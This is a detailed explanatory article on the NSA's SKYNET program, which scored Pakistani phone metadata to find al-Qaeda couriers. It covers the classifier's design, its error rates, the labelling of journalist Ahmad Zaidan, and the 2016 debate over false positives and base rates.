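# SKYNET, the NSA program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers

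## How the NSA searched Pakistani phone records for couriers, 2011 to 2012

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that analyzed mobile-phone records from Pakistan to find people who carried messages for al-Qaeda. Nearly everything the public knows about how it worked comes from two sets of NSA slides, which the American news site The Intercept published in May 2015 from the files of former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* covers the whole system, from the arrival of call records to the analysts who read the output. *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (2012) covers an experiment with one component, a classifier that scored phones by how much their use resembled that of known couriers.

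The NSA lists signals intelligence, the collection and analysis of foreign communications, as one of its two core missions, alongside cybersecurity. Much of this work uses metadata instead of the content of conversations. Phone company metadata includes who called whom, when, for how long and through which cell tower. From a month of these records, an analyst can see where a phone is kept overnight, which towns it is taken to and on which days, and whom its owner calls on arrival. NSA staff call this routine a pattern of life. They track it by selector, an identifier they can search for. In SKYNET, a selector was a phone number paired with the identity number of a SIM card, so one person with two SIM cards counted as two selectors.

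Couriers mattered because al-Qaeda's top leaders had stopped using phones and so left no phone metadata, but their couriers might. In the NSA's podcast episode *How We Found Bin Laden*, the agency's Jon Darby recalls that it had once collected some of Osama bin Laden's satellite-phone traffic. That access ended in 1998, after press reports about the phone. Darby, then a senior counterterrorism official, gave the date in *What Does the Death of Usama bin Laden Mean?* (2011), an interview in the NSA's internal newsletter shortly after US forces killed bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan. He said that bin Laden "had to conduct all of his business by courier" to avoid detection, and that the NSA had never picked up bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri.

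In the official account, a courier led the United States to bin Laden. According to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers*, CIA Director Leon Panetta told President Obama in late summer 2010 about a suspected courier known as Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti. The Intercept (2015) found a partial description of the NSA's role in a budget document sent to Congress in 2012. NSA analysts had followed "infrequent" phone numbers used by persons of interest, and CIA analysts then traced one of those numbers to bin Laden's compound. The NSA told The Washington Times (2024) that it helped identify the courier. The journalist Seymour Hersh calls the courier story a cover for a Pakistani informant, which the White House denies. The Intercept judged that the Snowden files do not settle the question.

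### From call records to travel reports

According to the cloud deck, SKYNET was a research collaboration among five organizations in three NSA directorates (Signals Intelligence, Research, and Technology). The deck also lists two outside partners, Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center that MIT runs for the US government. Softpedia's *NSA experiment tracks over 55 million phones* adds the Travel and Mobility Analysis Center from the same slide. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *MIT and Harvard worked with NSA on SKYNET project* drew attention to the two universities, but the slide only names them and doesn't describe what anyone there contributed.

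The NSA received Pakistani call records through a data flow with the cover name DEMONSPIT, which the cloud deck introduces as new. According to the deck, the records "are being acquired from major PK Telecom providers", which could mean that the companies handed them over or that the NSA took them without the companies' knowledge. A system called TUSKATTIRE put the records into the same format as the NSA's other call records and forwarded them to several computing clusters. One cluster condensed them into summaries for SKYNET's automated queries, and a second sent records to FASCIA, another NSA data store. A diagram in the deck seems to distinguish staff who could access all the DEMONSPIT data from staff who could see only the portion sent to FASCIA.

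The NSA based its queries on a courier's route. An early slide maps the route "as described by the targets" and marks it with days of the week. One end is in Waziristan, the mountainous tribal district on the Afghan border, and another is "probably" in Faisalabad. The next slide lists questions for the database. Which people made a round trip from Peshawar to either Lahore or Faisalabad during the last month? Whom does the traveler call on arrival? Who goes to or from Peshawar every other Sunday, and somewhere else every week? Who visits Akora Khattak, a town east of Peshawar, from time to time and also travels between Peshawar and Lahore? Many traders and students would fit one of these descriptions. The last question on the slide narrows the search to travelers who also often turned off or swapped their handsets, or who were one or two calls away from a suspect or a "tasked" selector, meaning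 one the NSA had already marked for surveillance.

Computers ran such searches in bulk. For each phone they assembled a "travel phrase", the sequence of places where it had appeared in a given period, and they picked out repeated visits to places of interest. A group of behavioral checks ran alongside:

- low use, with incoming calls only
- excessive swapping of SIM cards or handsets
- frequent disconnection from the network or powering down
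- "courier machine learning models"

The last item is the classifier that later made the program notorious, and it takes up one line on a crowded slide in the cloud deck. Other entries cover co-travelers, common contacts, airport visits, overnight trips, permanent moves and travel on particular weekdays. A sample report on Peshawar-to-Lahore travel covers 1 to 4 November 2011 and lists phone numbers with their travel phrases, the day of the journey, any tasked contacts and notes on behavior such as low use. Another sample concerns the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group, so the travel queries had uses beyond finding al-Qaeda's couriers.

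Analysts then used a tool called SMARTTRACKER to plot a selector's movements from tower to tower and look for "meetings" and "sidekicks". "Meetings" were other phones on the same cell at the same time as the potential courier, at the courier's destination. "Sidekicks" were phones that made the journey in tandem with the courier's. In the procedure the deck describes, analysts find common routes and meeting places, run a "cell soak" on each place (apparently a pull of every selector present during the meeting), check the results for shared contacts and handsets, then repeat the process with whichever selectors turn up. The closing diagram calls for a "human in the loop" to analyze the travel reports, "evaluate, add value, prioritize", so the automated stage produced leads for people to sort. The slides don't show how many leads the analysts threw out or what they required before passing one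 on.

### Dating the program

The slides carry the number 20070108. The technology site Ars Technica, in a February 2016 article that the Benton Institute excerpted, took this as a sign that development may have begun in 2007. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a catalogue entry for the cloud deck, gives January 8, 2007 as the document's date.

The number is the date of an NSA classification manual, so it does not date SKYNET or the documents that carry it. NSA staff who classify a document by applying existing guidance must list that guidance, usually with the line "Derived From: NSA/CSSM 1-52" followed by the manual's date. The NSA (2013) replaced the edition dated 8 January 2007 with a new one. The same line appears at the foot of the 2011 newsletter interview about bin Laden and on *Certification Exhibit F*, an unrelated exhibit from the US surveillance court. It also appears under a February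 2005 newsletter article in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, two years before that edition existed, presumably because the web page's footer updated automatically.

The slides' contents are better evidence of their dates. The cloud deck's sample queries are from November 2011, so the slides were finished that month or later. The courier deck's title page is dated 5 June 2012. The surveillance researcher Christopher Parsons dates the cloud deck to after June 2012 (Parsons, in *NSA Summaries*), but Parsons' copy has 40 pages and ends with the data experiments, while The Intercept's has 20. Parsons seems to have had both decks in one file and taken the date from the second half. The work may have begun earlier, but nothing in the slides points to 2007.

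### The courier classifier

The June 2012 experiment had a narrower aim than the travel queries. The NSA had a handful of selectors that it believed belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, and it tested whether a computer could find other phones that "behave similarly". The researchers ruled out call chaining, the usual technique of moving outward from a known number to its contacts and their contacts, because they wanted to find people who used phones in the same way but had no link to anyone already on file.

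The NSA searched about 55 million selectors, all those it had seen in Pakistan and had not seen leave Pakistan or Afghanistan. That figure counts selectors, not people, and it doesn't cover every phone in the country, since Pakistan had about 120 million handsets in use at the end of 2012, according to *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), an Ars Technica article reposted by Gorilla Radio Blog.

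For each selector, the researchers computed 80 features, numbers that summarize how someone moves and calls. The slides show only a few, including the average number of incoming voice calls a day and the number of different cells a phone had used, which was higher for the couriers than for typical Pakistani selectors. As a first check, the researchers grouped a sample of phones by similarity on all 80 features, and the selectors tied to al-Qaeda's leadership "mostly" ended up near one another.

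The researchers' first detector scored phones by their distance from the average courier. It represented each phone as a list of 80 numbers, x, one for each feature. The average, or centroid, of the six couriers it learned from was c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆) / 6, taken feature by feature. The closer any other phone was to c, the more courier-like it was rated. The researchers tried this with raw numbers and with normalized ones, rescaled so that a feature with large values did not outweigh the rest.

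The method is simple, but it uses only the couriers' records, so it cannot separate their rare habits from those they share with many other people in Pakistan. In early trials, the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where the false alarm and miss rates are equal) was 10 to 20 percent. Results were much worse when the researchers compared the couriers with a more realistic group of phones that had been seen in Pakistan, had never been seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the NSA's partner countries.

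The NSA then used a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that learns from examples of both couriers and other people. A random forest is built from decision trees, each of which is a short series of yes-or-no questions. For example, an invented tree with two questions might label a phone's user a courier if the phone has used more than 40 different cells this month and the user has placed fewer than one call a day. It would label everyone else "not a courier", including a truck driver who travels through enough cells but calls customers all day. The computer picks the questions and cutoffs by testing which ones best separate the known couriers from everyone else.

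A single decision tree tends to fit the quirks of its training examples, especially when so few of them are couriers. A random forest therefore combines many trees, each built from a random part of the data, and a phone's score is the share of trees that classify its user as a courier. The version with the published scores seems to have used fewer than the 80 variables usually cited in press accounts, because the NSA's results table labels the forest rows "outgoing", which probably refers to features of the calls a phone's user placed.

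### The test and its results

The researchers had seven phone-number and SIM pairs from known couriers. They trained the classifier on six pairs, checked how high it scored the seventh, and repeated the test until each pair had been left out once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 selectors at random from the Pakistani records and assumed all were innocent. This assumption introduces little error because couriers are so rare, but the design as a whole was disputed in 2016.

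Six examples are very few to learn from, so the team looked for more. They searched Anchory, a database of NSA intelligence reports, for reports that contained both the word "courier" and "S2I11", apparently the designation of an NSA office. They collected the phone numbers from these reports, dropped any that were not mobile, and kept the selectors whose travel looked "interesting" in SMARTTRACKER. The slides do not record how many remained. These added examples were weaker evidence than the original seven. A number in a report about couriers may belong to someone else, such as a courier's relative. By choosing phones for their travel, the researchers also built their own idea of a courier into the data the classifier was supposed to learn from.

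| Method and training data | Features used | False alarms, with the bar set to miss half the couriers | Mean reciprocal rank | Already tasked, among the 500 highest scores | Already tasked, among the 100 highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid, known couriers | all | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Centroid, known couriers | outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
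| Random forest, known couriers | outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers plus Anchory | outgoing | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

Each classifier gives every phone a score, and the false alarm rate depends on how high a score counts as a match. A lower threshold catches more couriers but also flags more bystanders. The researchers set the threshold so that half of the real couriers fell below it, a 50% miss rate, and measured the share of random phones that still cleared it. The centroid on all features flagged 20%, or 20,000 of the 100,000 phones, which is useless for a search. On outgoing features alone it flagged 43%, hardly better than the 50% expected from chance. The forest reduced the rate to 0.18%, about 180 phones, and adding the Anchory examples reduced it to 0.008%, about eight. The title of the slide reporting the 0.18% rate is that the couriers can be found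 "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

Mean reciprocal rank depends mainly on the couriers ranked near the very top of the list. Each of the seven held-out couriers scores 1/r, where r is its rank among the test phones, and the measure is the average of those scores: (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r₇) / 7. One courier in second place, one in fifth and the other five hundreds of places lower would give a result of about 1/9.9, so that score does not mean that couriers typically ranked tenth.

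The extra training data made the forest's mean reciprocal rank slightly worse, from 1/9.9 to 1/14, but improved its false alarm rate more than twentyfold. Both could happen because the false alarm rate at 50% misses depends on the median courier's rank, which rose from roughly 180th to roughly ninth, while at least one courier near the top must have dropped. The deck's final slide quotes the 0.008% false alarm rate and, a line below, a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10", but these best figures come from two different versions of the classifier.

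The last two columns come from a larger run, in which the researchers scored all 55 million selectors. They had no list of true couriers to check these results against, so they counted how many of the top scorers the NSA had already tasked, or placed under surveillance. Random guessing would put an average of 0.64 tasked selectors in the top 500 and 0.13 in the top 100. The forest with the Anchory data put 21 in the top 500 and 6 in the top 100, and the deck describes the six as a 46-fold improvement over chance. Parsons writes in his summary that the experiment "led to" the tasking of the 21 selectors, but the chance figures make sense only if the NSA had tasked them beforehand. Those figures also imply that around 0.13% of the selectors were tasked. If that rate holds for all 55 million, the NSA had some 70,000 Pakistani selectors under surveillance.

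The NSA tasks phones for many reasons, so a tasked phone did not necessarily belong to a courier. These columns measure how closely the classifier's scores matched the agency's existing suspicions of any kind. They show that the scores were not random, but they don't measure the list's precision (the share of flagged phones that really belonged to couriers). Of the top 500 selectors, 479 were not tasked. The researchers treated some of these as discoveries, "untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns", though nothing in the deck indicates that anyone had yet investigated who owned them. Among the selectors that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the NSA attributed the highest-scoring one to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist.

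The researchers were fairly cautious about their results. They titled the last part of the slide deck "Preliminary SIGINT Findings", wrote that they were "on the right track" but had much still to do, and called the number of tasked selectors near the top of the detector's ranking "hopefully indicative" of how it would perform "in the wild".

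## The disclosure of May 2015 and the case of Ahmad Zaidan

The Intercept made SKYNET public on 8 May 2015 in a report centered on Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan, a Syrian, had spent his career covering the Taliban and al-Qaeda and had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once. The report revealed that the US government had labeled him a member of al-Qaeda and put him on a watch list of suspected terrorists. It also noted that the program shares its name with the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

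The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, declined to tell The Intercept why Zaidan was on the list or what tied him to al-Qaeda. The NSA also declined to answer detailed questions about SKYNET, including how it used information about the people it identified.

### The Zaidan slide

The slide appears near the end of the June 2012 courier deck, among the preliminary findings, and is titled "The highest scoring selector that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore is PROB AHMED ZAIDAN". "PROB" appears to mean "probably". Below the title, the NSA listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, a member of the Muslim Brotherhood (an Islamist movement with branches in many Arab countries) and an employee of Al Jazeera. The original slide also included his photograph and watch-list number.

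Zaidan's phone ranked first among those that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore, not among all 55 million selectors. The slide deck gives neither his score nor his overall rank, and phones that had not been to both cities may have scored higher. Peshawar to Lahore was one of the journeys the NSA associated with couriers, but Islamabad, where Zaidan worked, lies between the two cities, and a bureau chief there would have ordinary reasons to visit both.

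"PROB" indicates doubt about whose phone it was. The two membership labels have no such qualifier, and the deck contains no evidence for either. No slide calls Zaidan a courier, although emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015), a blog post from the day of the disclosure, said the NSA had identified him as one.

The suspicion of Zaidan almost certainly came from a source other than the classifier. His watch-list number was from the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), a US government database of more than a million names of people with suspected connections to terrorism. The Intercept inferred from the number that the government already had a file on him. The label identifying him as a member of the Muslim Brotherhood must also have come from another source, because a score based on phone use could not show that he belonged to it.

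Zaidan's years of reporting on al-Qaeda could have put him in the watch-list database and also produced the travel and calls that the classifier picked out. Because the watch-list entry and the high score may have had this same innocent cause, one does not necessarily support the other as evidence.

A partly legible list on the next slide appears to show other high scorers. According to The Intercept, it includes people with supposed links to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, Inter-Services Intelligence, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Intelligence officers may well travel the same routes as militants and be just as careful with their phones, so their presence on the list suggests that the classifier was detecting habits that several kinds of people share.

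### Zaidan's denial and his contacts with al-Qaeda

Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not a member of al-Qaeda or the Muslim Brotherhood. In a written statement, he said that inferring a journalist's affiliations from contacts, call logs or sources was an "absurd distortion of the truth". Al Jazeera, which the government of Qatar funds, called the labeling "yet another attempt at using questionable techniques to target our journalists".

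American forces bombed Al Jazeera's Kabul office in November 2001, and the Pentagon called the building a known al-Qaeda facility. The United States also held one of the network's cameramen, Sami al-Hajj, at Guantanamo Bay for six years and released him in 2008 without charge. Relations had improved by 2011, the year before the date on the Zaidan slide, when Secretary of State Hillary Clinton praised the network for broadcasting "real news".

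Peter Bergen, an American journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, had known Zaidan for more than a decade and called him "a first class journalist". Bergen told The Intercept that Zaidan had access no Western reporter had, and that if this was grounds for suspicion, every reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. As an example of that access, Bergen cited the 2001 wedding of bin Laden's son, which Zaidan covered soon after the bombing of the American warship USS Cole. Zaidan heard bin Laden recite a poem there that implied responsibility for the attack.

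Zaidan defended himself in an Al Jazeera opinion piece a week after the disclosure. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted him calling himself a "mediator of sorts" between parties that had stopped talking. He complained that the NSA had ignored his public announcements of his trips around Pakistan and to Kabul, Kandahar and the tribal areas. He also reserved the right to take legal action, according to ARY News' *Al-Jazeera's Islamabad Bureau Chief says reserves right to take legal action* (2015).

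The Syrian government made the accusation before the United States did. Zaidan returned to Syria in early 2012, after almost 35 years away, to report from a rebel stronghold. Soon afterward, he said in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Syrian state television claimed that he belonged to al-Qaeda and that Ayman al-Zawahiri had sent him. The NSA's slide dates from June 2012, but nothing in the deck connects its label to the Syrian claim.

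Zaidan did have contacts with al-Qaeda, and he had described them openly. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden speaking. In 2004 someone left another bin Laden tape at the gate of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, and the guard brought it in with the mail. The network broadcast bin Laden's messages.

Letters that US forces captured in bin Laden's compound discuss Zaidan. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get questions from "brother Ahmad Zaydan" for a planned documentary and to suggest the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks as a good date. He wanted any further input to be indirect, writing that if the documentary was to succeed, "we should not get involved in the details of how it is run". He also didn't want Zaidan to interview his family. Three months earlier he had warned that someone might be monitoring journalists, "especially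 Ahmad Zaydan", without their knowledge, perhaps with a tracking chip hidden in their belongings.

These passages count against the NSA's label. Bin Laden wanted to influence the film and expected to have to do it discreetly, which would be odd if Zaidan were his subordinate. He treated Zaidan as a journalist who was useful to al-Qaeda and, through no fault of his own, a security risk. "Brother" is a common form of address among Muslims, so it proves little.

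### Whether the match was an error

The Intercept wrote that the match raised "troubling questions" about finding terrorists through metadata, and Ars Technica's February 2016 article also treated it as a failure. The blog emptywheel had gone further, writing that the NSA's metadata "erroneously concluded that Zaidan is a terrorist", though it acknowledged in the same post that he was already a target. The science writer Martin Robbins disagreed in The Guardian in February 2016, arguing that a journalist who had met al-Qaeda's leaders and received their tapes is just the kind of person a courier detector should find.

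Robbins has a good point about behavior, since Zaidan's phone use apparently resembled that of the known couriers. But the classifier had no data on his interviews or the tapes, which had reached him eight and ten years earlier. His work could raise his score only by affecting where he went and how he used his phone, which it may well have done. In December 2011 he released a documentary about bin Laden's years in Pakistan and Afghanistan, for which he interviewed Taliban fighters, officials and other journalists. The deck doesn't date the phone records behind his score, so the film is only a plausible explanation.

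Zaidan's score would mean even less if the NSA had trained the classifier on data from his phone. The deck does not show whether his number was in any of the intelligence reports that supplied the extra training examples, or which version of the classifier ranked him first.

Although Zaidan behaved like a courier, no public evidence shows him carrying secret messages between al-Qaeda's members. According to the public record, other people brought him tapes and his network broadcast them, which served al-Qaeda's wish for publicity. The government may hold evidence that it has never released. Based on the public evidence, he was a false positive in the sense that the classifier gave a high score to someone who was not a courier. The term is loose here because the search of all 55 million selectors produced a ranking, with no cutoff above which a phone counted as a match. One case can't establish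 how often the classifier was wrong.

It matters whether the NSA recognized the mistake because, as emptywheel pointed out, a system that learns from examples depends on people to check whether its matches are correct. If analysts recorded Zaidan as a confirmed success and trained the next version on his phone, that version would be better at finding journalists. The deck doesn't show whether they did, but the researchers presented him as a finding, with no sign that they saw his job as another explanation for his score.

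None of this made him a legitimate target for killing. A journalist who interviews fighters remains a civilian under the laws of war, and similar phone use is not evidence of taking part in hostilities. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, summarized the Guardian article as treating the program's matches as leads for tracking an organization, "not likely targets themselves". Whether he was a legitimate target for surveillance is a harder question, because an agency looking for al-Qaeda's couriers could learn a good deal from the phone of a man to whom they delivered tapes, even if it was sure he had done nothing wrong. Zaidan later sued the US government, believing it had put him on a kill list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*, the court found that a listing in an intelligence database did not show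 this.

### Reporters who fit the pattern

Press-freedom groups objected to the surveillance as well as the label. Bob Dietz of the Committee to Protect Journalists warned in a statement (CPJ, 2015) that treating newsgathering as evidence of terrorism "risks chilling the vital work of the media", especially in Pakistan, where reporters routinely interview the Taliban and other militants. His colleague Geoffrey King argued that with enough data "anyone can end up fitting a 'suspicious' pattern", and that journalists are particularly exposed because they move through so many parts of society. "Anyone" is an exaggeration, since most people's phone records look nothing like a courier's, but the records of reporters who cover militants might. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that part of the job of journalists and human rights workers is "to talk to people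 the government doesn't want them to talk to".

The usual precautions for protecting a source could make a reporter look more like a courier. A reporter might switch off a phone before a meeting or keep a separate SIM card for sensitive calls, and SKYNET's travel searches checked for frequent power-downs and SIM swapping. Analysts also looked for "sidekicks" and "meetings", which could bring a reporter's driver, translator or source under suspicion.

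Zaidan saw discrimination as well. He told The Intercept that no one objected when Bergen or the British reporter Robert Fisk met bin Laden, and asked why a non-Westerner should come under suspicion for it. He also feared for his life: "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you." He added that someone else might attack him and leave the United States to take the blame. He still defended the decision to publish his name, because he would have published such a story about bin Laden and could not ask for different treatment.

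### From Al Jazeera to the Syrian presidency

The disclosure forced Zaidan to leave Pakistan, according to The New Arab, and Middle East Eye later described him as based in Qatar. On 15 August 2025 the Syrian presidency announced his appointment as media adviser to President Ahmed al-Sharaa, Jordan Daily reported. Othman (2026) still described him as al-Sharaa's media adviser on 15 October 2026, in *زيدان يبارك للسوريين بالقبض على "علي كيالي" ويؤكد استمرار ملاحقة مرتكبي الجرائم*, a report for Syria's state news agency.

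A week after his appointment, Zaidan published an article on Al Jazeera's website that urged the Syrian Muslim Brotherhood to dissolve itself. Al-Sharaa had asked him that summer to persuade its leaders to do so, according to unnamed sources cited in Syria in Transition's *Islamists versus Islamists*. The article revived the question of whether Zaidan had belonged to the Brotherhood himself. Omar Kush calls him a former member in *Will the Muslim Brotherhood in Syria really dissolve itself?*, an Al Jazeera opinion piece reprinted by Zaman al-Wasl. Jordan Daily implies the same when it refers to "one of its former figures".

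Neither gives dates or a source, so the evidence is thin. It does not necessarily contradict Zaidan's 2015 denial, since he could have left the Brotherhood long before. The denial is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a Syrian with a past in the movement had good reason not to admit it. A 1980 Syrian decree prescribed execution for any member of the Brotherhood, and Kush writes that Bashar al-Assad's government kept it in force. At most, then, the NSA's Brotherhood label may have had some basis in his earlier life.

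This does not support the al-Qaeda label. The Muslim Brotherhood is a separate organization, and its Syrian branch publicly rejected violence in 2001. Al-Sharaa led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch before breaking with the group in 2016, but a job in his government that began in 2025 is not evidence that Zaidan belonged to al-Qaeda in 2012.

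## The 2016 dispute over the error rates

In an Ars Technica article published on 16 February 2016, Christian Grothoff, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, and the freelance reporter J.M. Porup argued that SKYNET's classifier was scientifically unsound and that its mistakes might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent Pakistanis. Their main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who had testified before war crimes tribunals. Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" and "completely bullshit". The NSA did not respond to requests for comment.

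Ball was milder in comments reported in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*. He said that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The slides support some of his criticism and contradict some of it.

### Seven phones

Ball's first objection was that the NSA had very few known couriers, only six to train on at a time. With so few examples, coincidences look like patterns. For a feature unrelated to being a courier, the chance that all six training phones fall on the same side of the national median is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. If 80 such features were independent of one another, this would happen by chance for two or three of them.

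Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, describe this as a general weakness of counterterrorism classifiers. Each added feature makes a meaningless correlation more likely, and agencies don't know of enough terrorists to rule these correlations out. The NSA's held-out test gave some protection, because a coincidence found in six phones would not be expected to appear in the seventh. A forest that had learned mostly coincidences would have ranked the held-out phones poorly.

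Seven test cases are too few to give a precise error rate. If the researchers set the threshold at the middle courier's score, four of the seven couriers reached it. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 18% to 90%. The "50% miss rate" is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of about 10% to 80% among similar couriers.

Even that range assumes that the seven phones belonged to seven people, but the slides count only pairs of phone numbers and SIMs. If one man used two of the SIMs, the second stayed in the training data when the researchers held out the first. That would have made the test easier, because the classifier had already been trained on his habits. One slide in the NSA deck appears to label four of the courier phones "Remote Comms" and three "Local Comms", without explanation. The labels could describe two kinds of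 courier, or two phones that one courier used for different purposes.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had the same shortage of examples. According to a 2011 GCHQ research document quoted in emptywheel's *Data Mining Research Problem Book, Working Thread*, machine learning had had "surprisingly little impact" at the agency, mainly because training sets were hard to create. Staff often did not know the right answer for enough cases, and communication patterns changed, so any classifier needed regular retraining. GCHQ reported success with random forests that detected spam and payphones, for which examples are presumably easier to find.

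### Testing on the training data

In the article's harshest phrase, Ball said that *if* the NSA was testing the classifier on the records it had trained on, "their assessment of the fit is completely bullshit". The NSA did not do this for the couriers. As Grothoff and Porup reported a few lines earlier, the researchers held out each pair and scored it with a classifier that had not been trained on it.

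The slides are less clear about whether the NSA researchers trained and tested the forest on the same sample of ordinary phones. The researchers trained it to tell couriers from other Pakistanis "using 100k random selectors", and their results table is headed "100k Test Selectors".

If the innocent people's phones used to test the forest were also used to train it, the reported false alarm rate is too low. In a standard random forest, each tree trains on a random draw that includes about 63% of the cases, and a fully grown tree nearly always classifies those correctly. Suppose 30% of the trees that had not trained on an innocent person's phone would classify it as a courier's. If the researchers scored that phone with the whole forest, nearly all the wrong votes would come from the 37% of trees that had not trained on it, and its score would drop to about 11%. The scores of the held-out couriers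 would not drop in this way, so the couriers would look easier to separate from the public than they were. The usual remedy is to score each phone only with the trees that did not train on it. The slides don't show whether the researchers did this.

The extra training examples from Anchory reports raise a further doubt, because the seven known couriers are the sort of people those reports would cover. If the new examples included a held-out courier's phone, or another phone of his, the test was no longer fair. Nothing in the deck indicates that the researchers checked for this overlap, so the lower false alarm rate of 0.008% deserves less trust than the earlier 0.18%.

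One of the researchers' findings is also partly circular. They trained the classifier on Anchory phones chosen for "interesting" travel, then reported that it had found more phones with interesting travel.

Grothoff and Porup also objected that the sampling distorted the social networks in the data. The 100,000 ordinary phones were chosen at random, so few of them would have called one another, while the known couriers came from a single cluster and remained "strongly interconnected". A classifier might then pick out couriers merely because their connections had survived the sampling.

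This would be a serious flaw if the researchers had calculated the features from calls within the sample. More likely they calculated them from each phone's full record, so sampling would not change them. A phone that called twelve numbers in a month would still be recorded as calling twelve. The features visible on the slides, such as the number of cells visited, describe individual phones, and the researchers ruled out call chaining from known selectors.

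Grothoff and Porup would have preferred to mix the couriers into the population before drawing the sample, but they acknowledged that this could not have worked. A draw of 100,000 from 55 million would include one of the seven couriers about once in 80 attempts. A normal solution is to keep every rare case and sample the common ones. This doesn't distort the error rates, because the miss rate is calculated only from the couriers and the false alarm rate only from everyone else.

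The description of the couriers as a cluster also matters because men who worked for the same leaders may have shared routes and habits. If so, the test measured how well the classifier could find another member of a known group, which is easier than finding a courier from a group the NSA had never come across.

Ball called this "the larger point" and said the model would "totally overlook" anyone statistically different from the people it had trained on. "Totally" is too strong, since a courier who differed in some habits could still score highly on others. But the NSA had already identified the known couriers, presumably in part through their phones, so more careful couriers would be missing from the examples. The search also left out every phone seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, so a courier who took his phone to the Gulf could not appear in the results.

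### From error rates to numbers of people

Couriers are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them even when the false alarm rate is low. Among 55 million selectors, a rate of 0.18% produces 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% produces 4,400.

Many accounts say that the lower rate, 0.008%, would mean 15,000 people wrongly flagged. That number comes from the Ars Technica article, which applied the rate to Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million, although the NSA had scored only 55 million selectors. Martin Robbins repeated it in The Guardian while criticizing the article. SiliconANGLE (2016) mistakenly paired the 0.008% rate with 99,000 people. Applying the rate to the 55 million selectors gives 4,400 phones and SIMs, so the number of people would be somewhat smaller. This estimate is based on about eight phones in a sample of 100,000, and chance variation in so small a count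 gives a range of roughly 1,900 to 8,700.

The precision of the matches depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. If N is the number of selectors, C the number that belong to couriers, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = (1 − m)C / [(1 − m)C + f(N − C)].

With half the couriers missed, the formula gives these results for the full search:

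| False alarm rate | Courier phones in the population (assumed) | Courier phones found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 100 | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.18% | 1,000 | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |
| 0.008% | 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

On the most favorable of these assumptions, nine out of ten matches would be wrong. The figures are still far better than the ratio in the title of Munk's (2017) literature review, *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*. If there were 100 courier phones to find, SKYNET's lower rate would mean 88 false alarms for each one found, and the higher rate 1,980.

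Ball also explained why the NSA would accept missing half the couriers. Because nearly everyone is innocent, lowering the threshold enough to catch one more courier could flag thousands more innocent people. Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Ars Technica that when Google makes a mistake, people see an ad for a car they don't want, and when a government makes one, "they kill innocents". His comparison assumes that a match could lead to a strike. If matches are only used to choose phones for closer examination, 10% precision might be quite useful.

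The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) attributed SKYNET's mistakes to the base-rate fallacy, the error of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. The column also noted that many readers doubted the NSA could have missed such an elementary error. The problem was well known. Schneier wrote in a July 2006 blog post, *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, that "Everyone at NSA certainly knows Bayes' Theorem", the rule behind the precision formula.

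The slides support the doubters. The researchers did not commit the fallacy of treating a low false alarm rate as proof that most matches were couriers. They also checked how many of the top scorers among all 55 million selectors were already under surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500 and took this as an encouraging sign, not as proof.

### Searching a smaller group

George Danezis, a security and privacy researcher at University College London, agreed that a 0.18% false alarm rate across 55 million people would produce a huge number of errors. But he told Ars Technica that if the NSA applied the classifier only to people within two calls of known suspects, couriers would be much more common among them and a larger share of the matches would be correct.

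If 20,000 phones were within two calls of a suspect and 50 of them belonged to couriers, a classifier with the same error rates would find 25 of the couriers' phones and wrongly flag 36 others. About 41% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers, compared with 0.05% in a national search with 100 courier phones.

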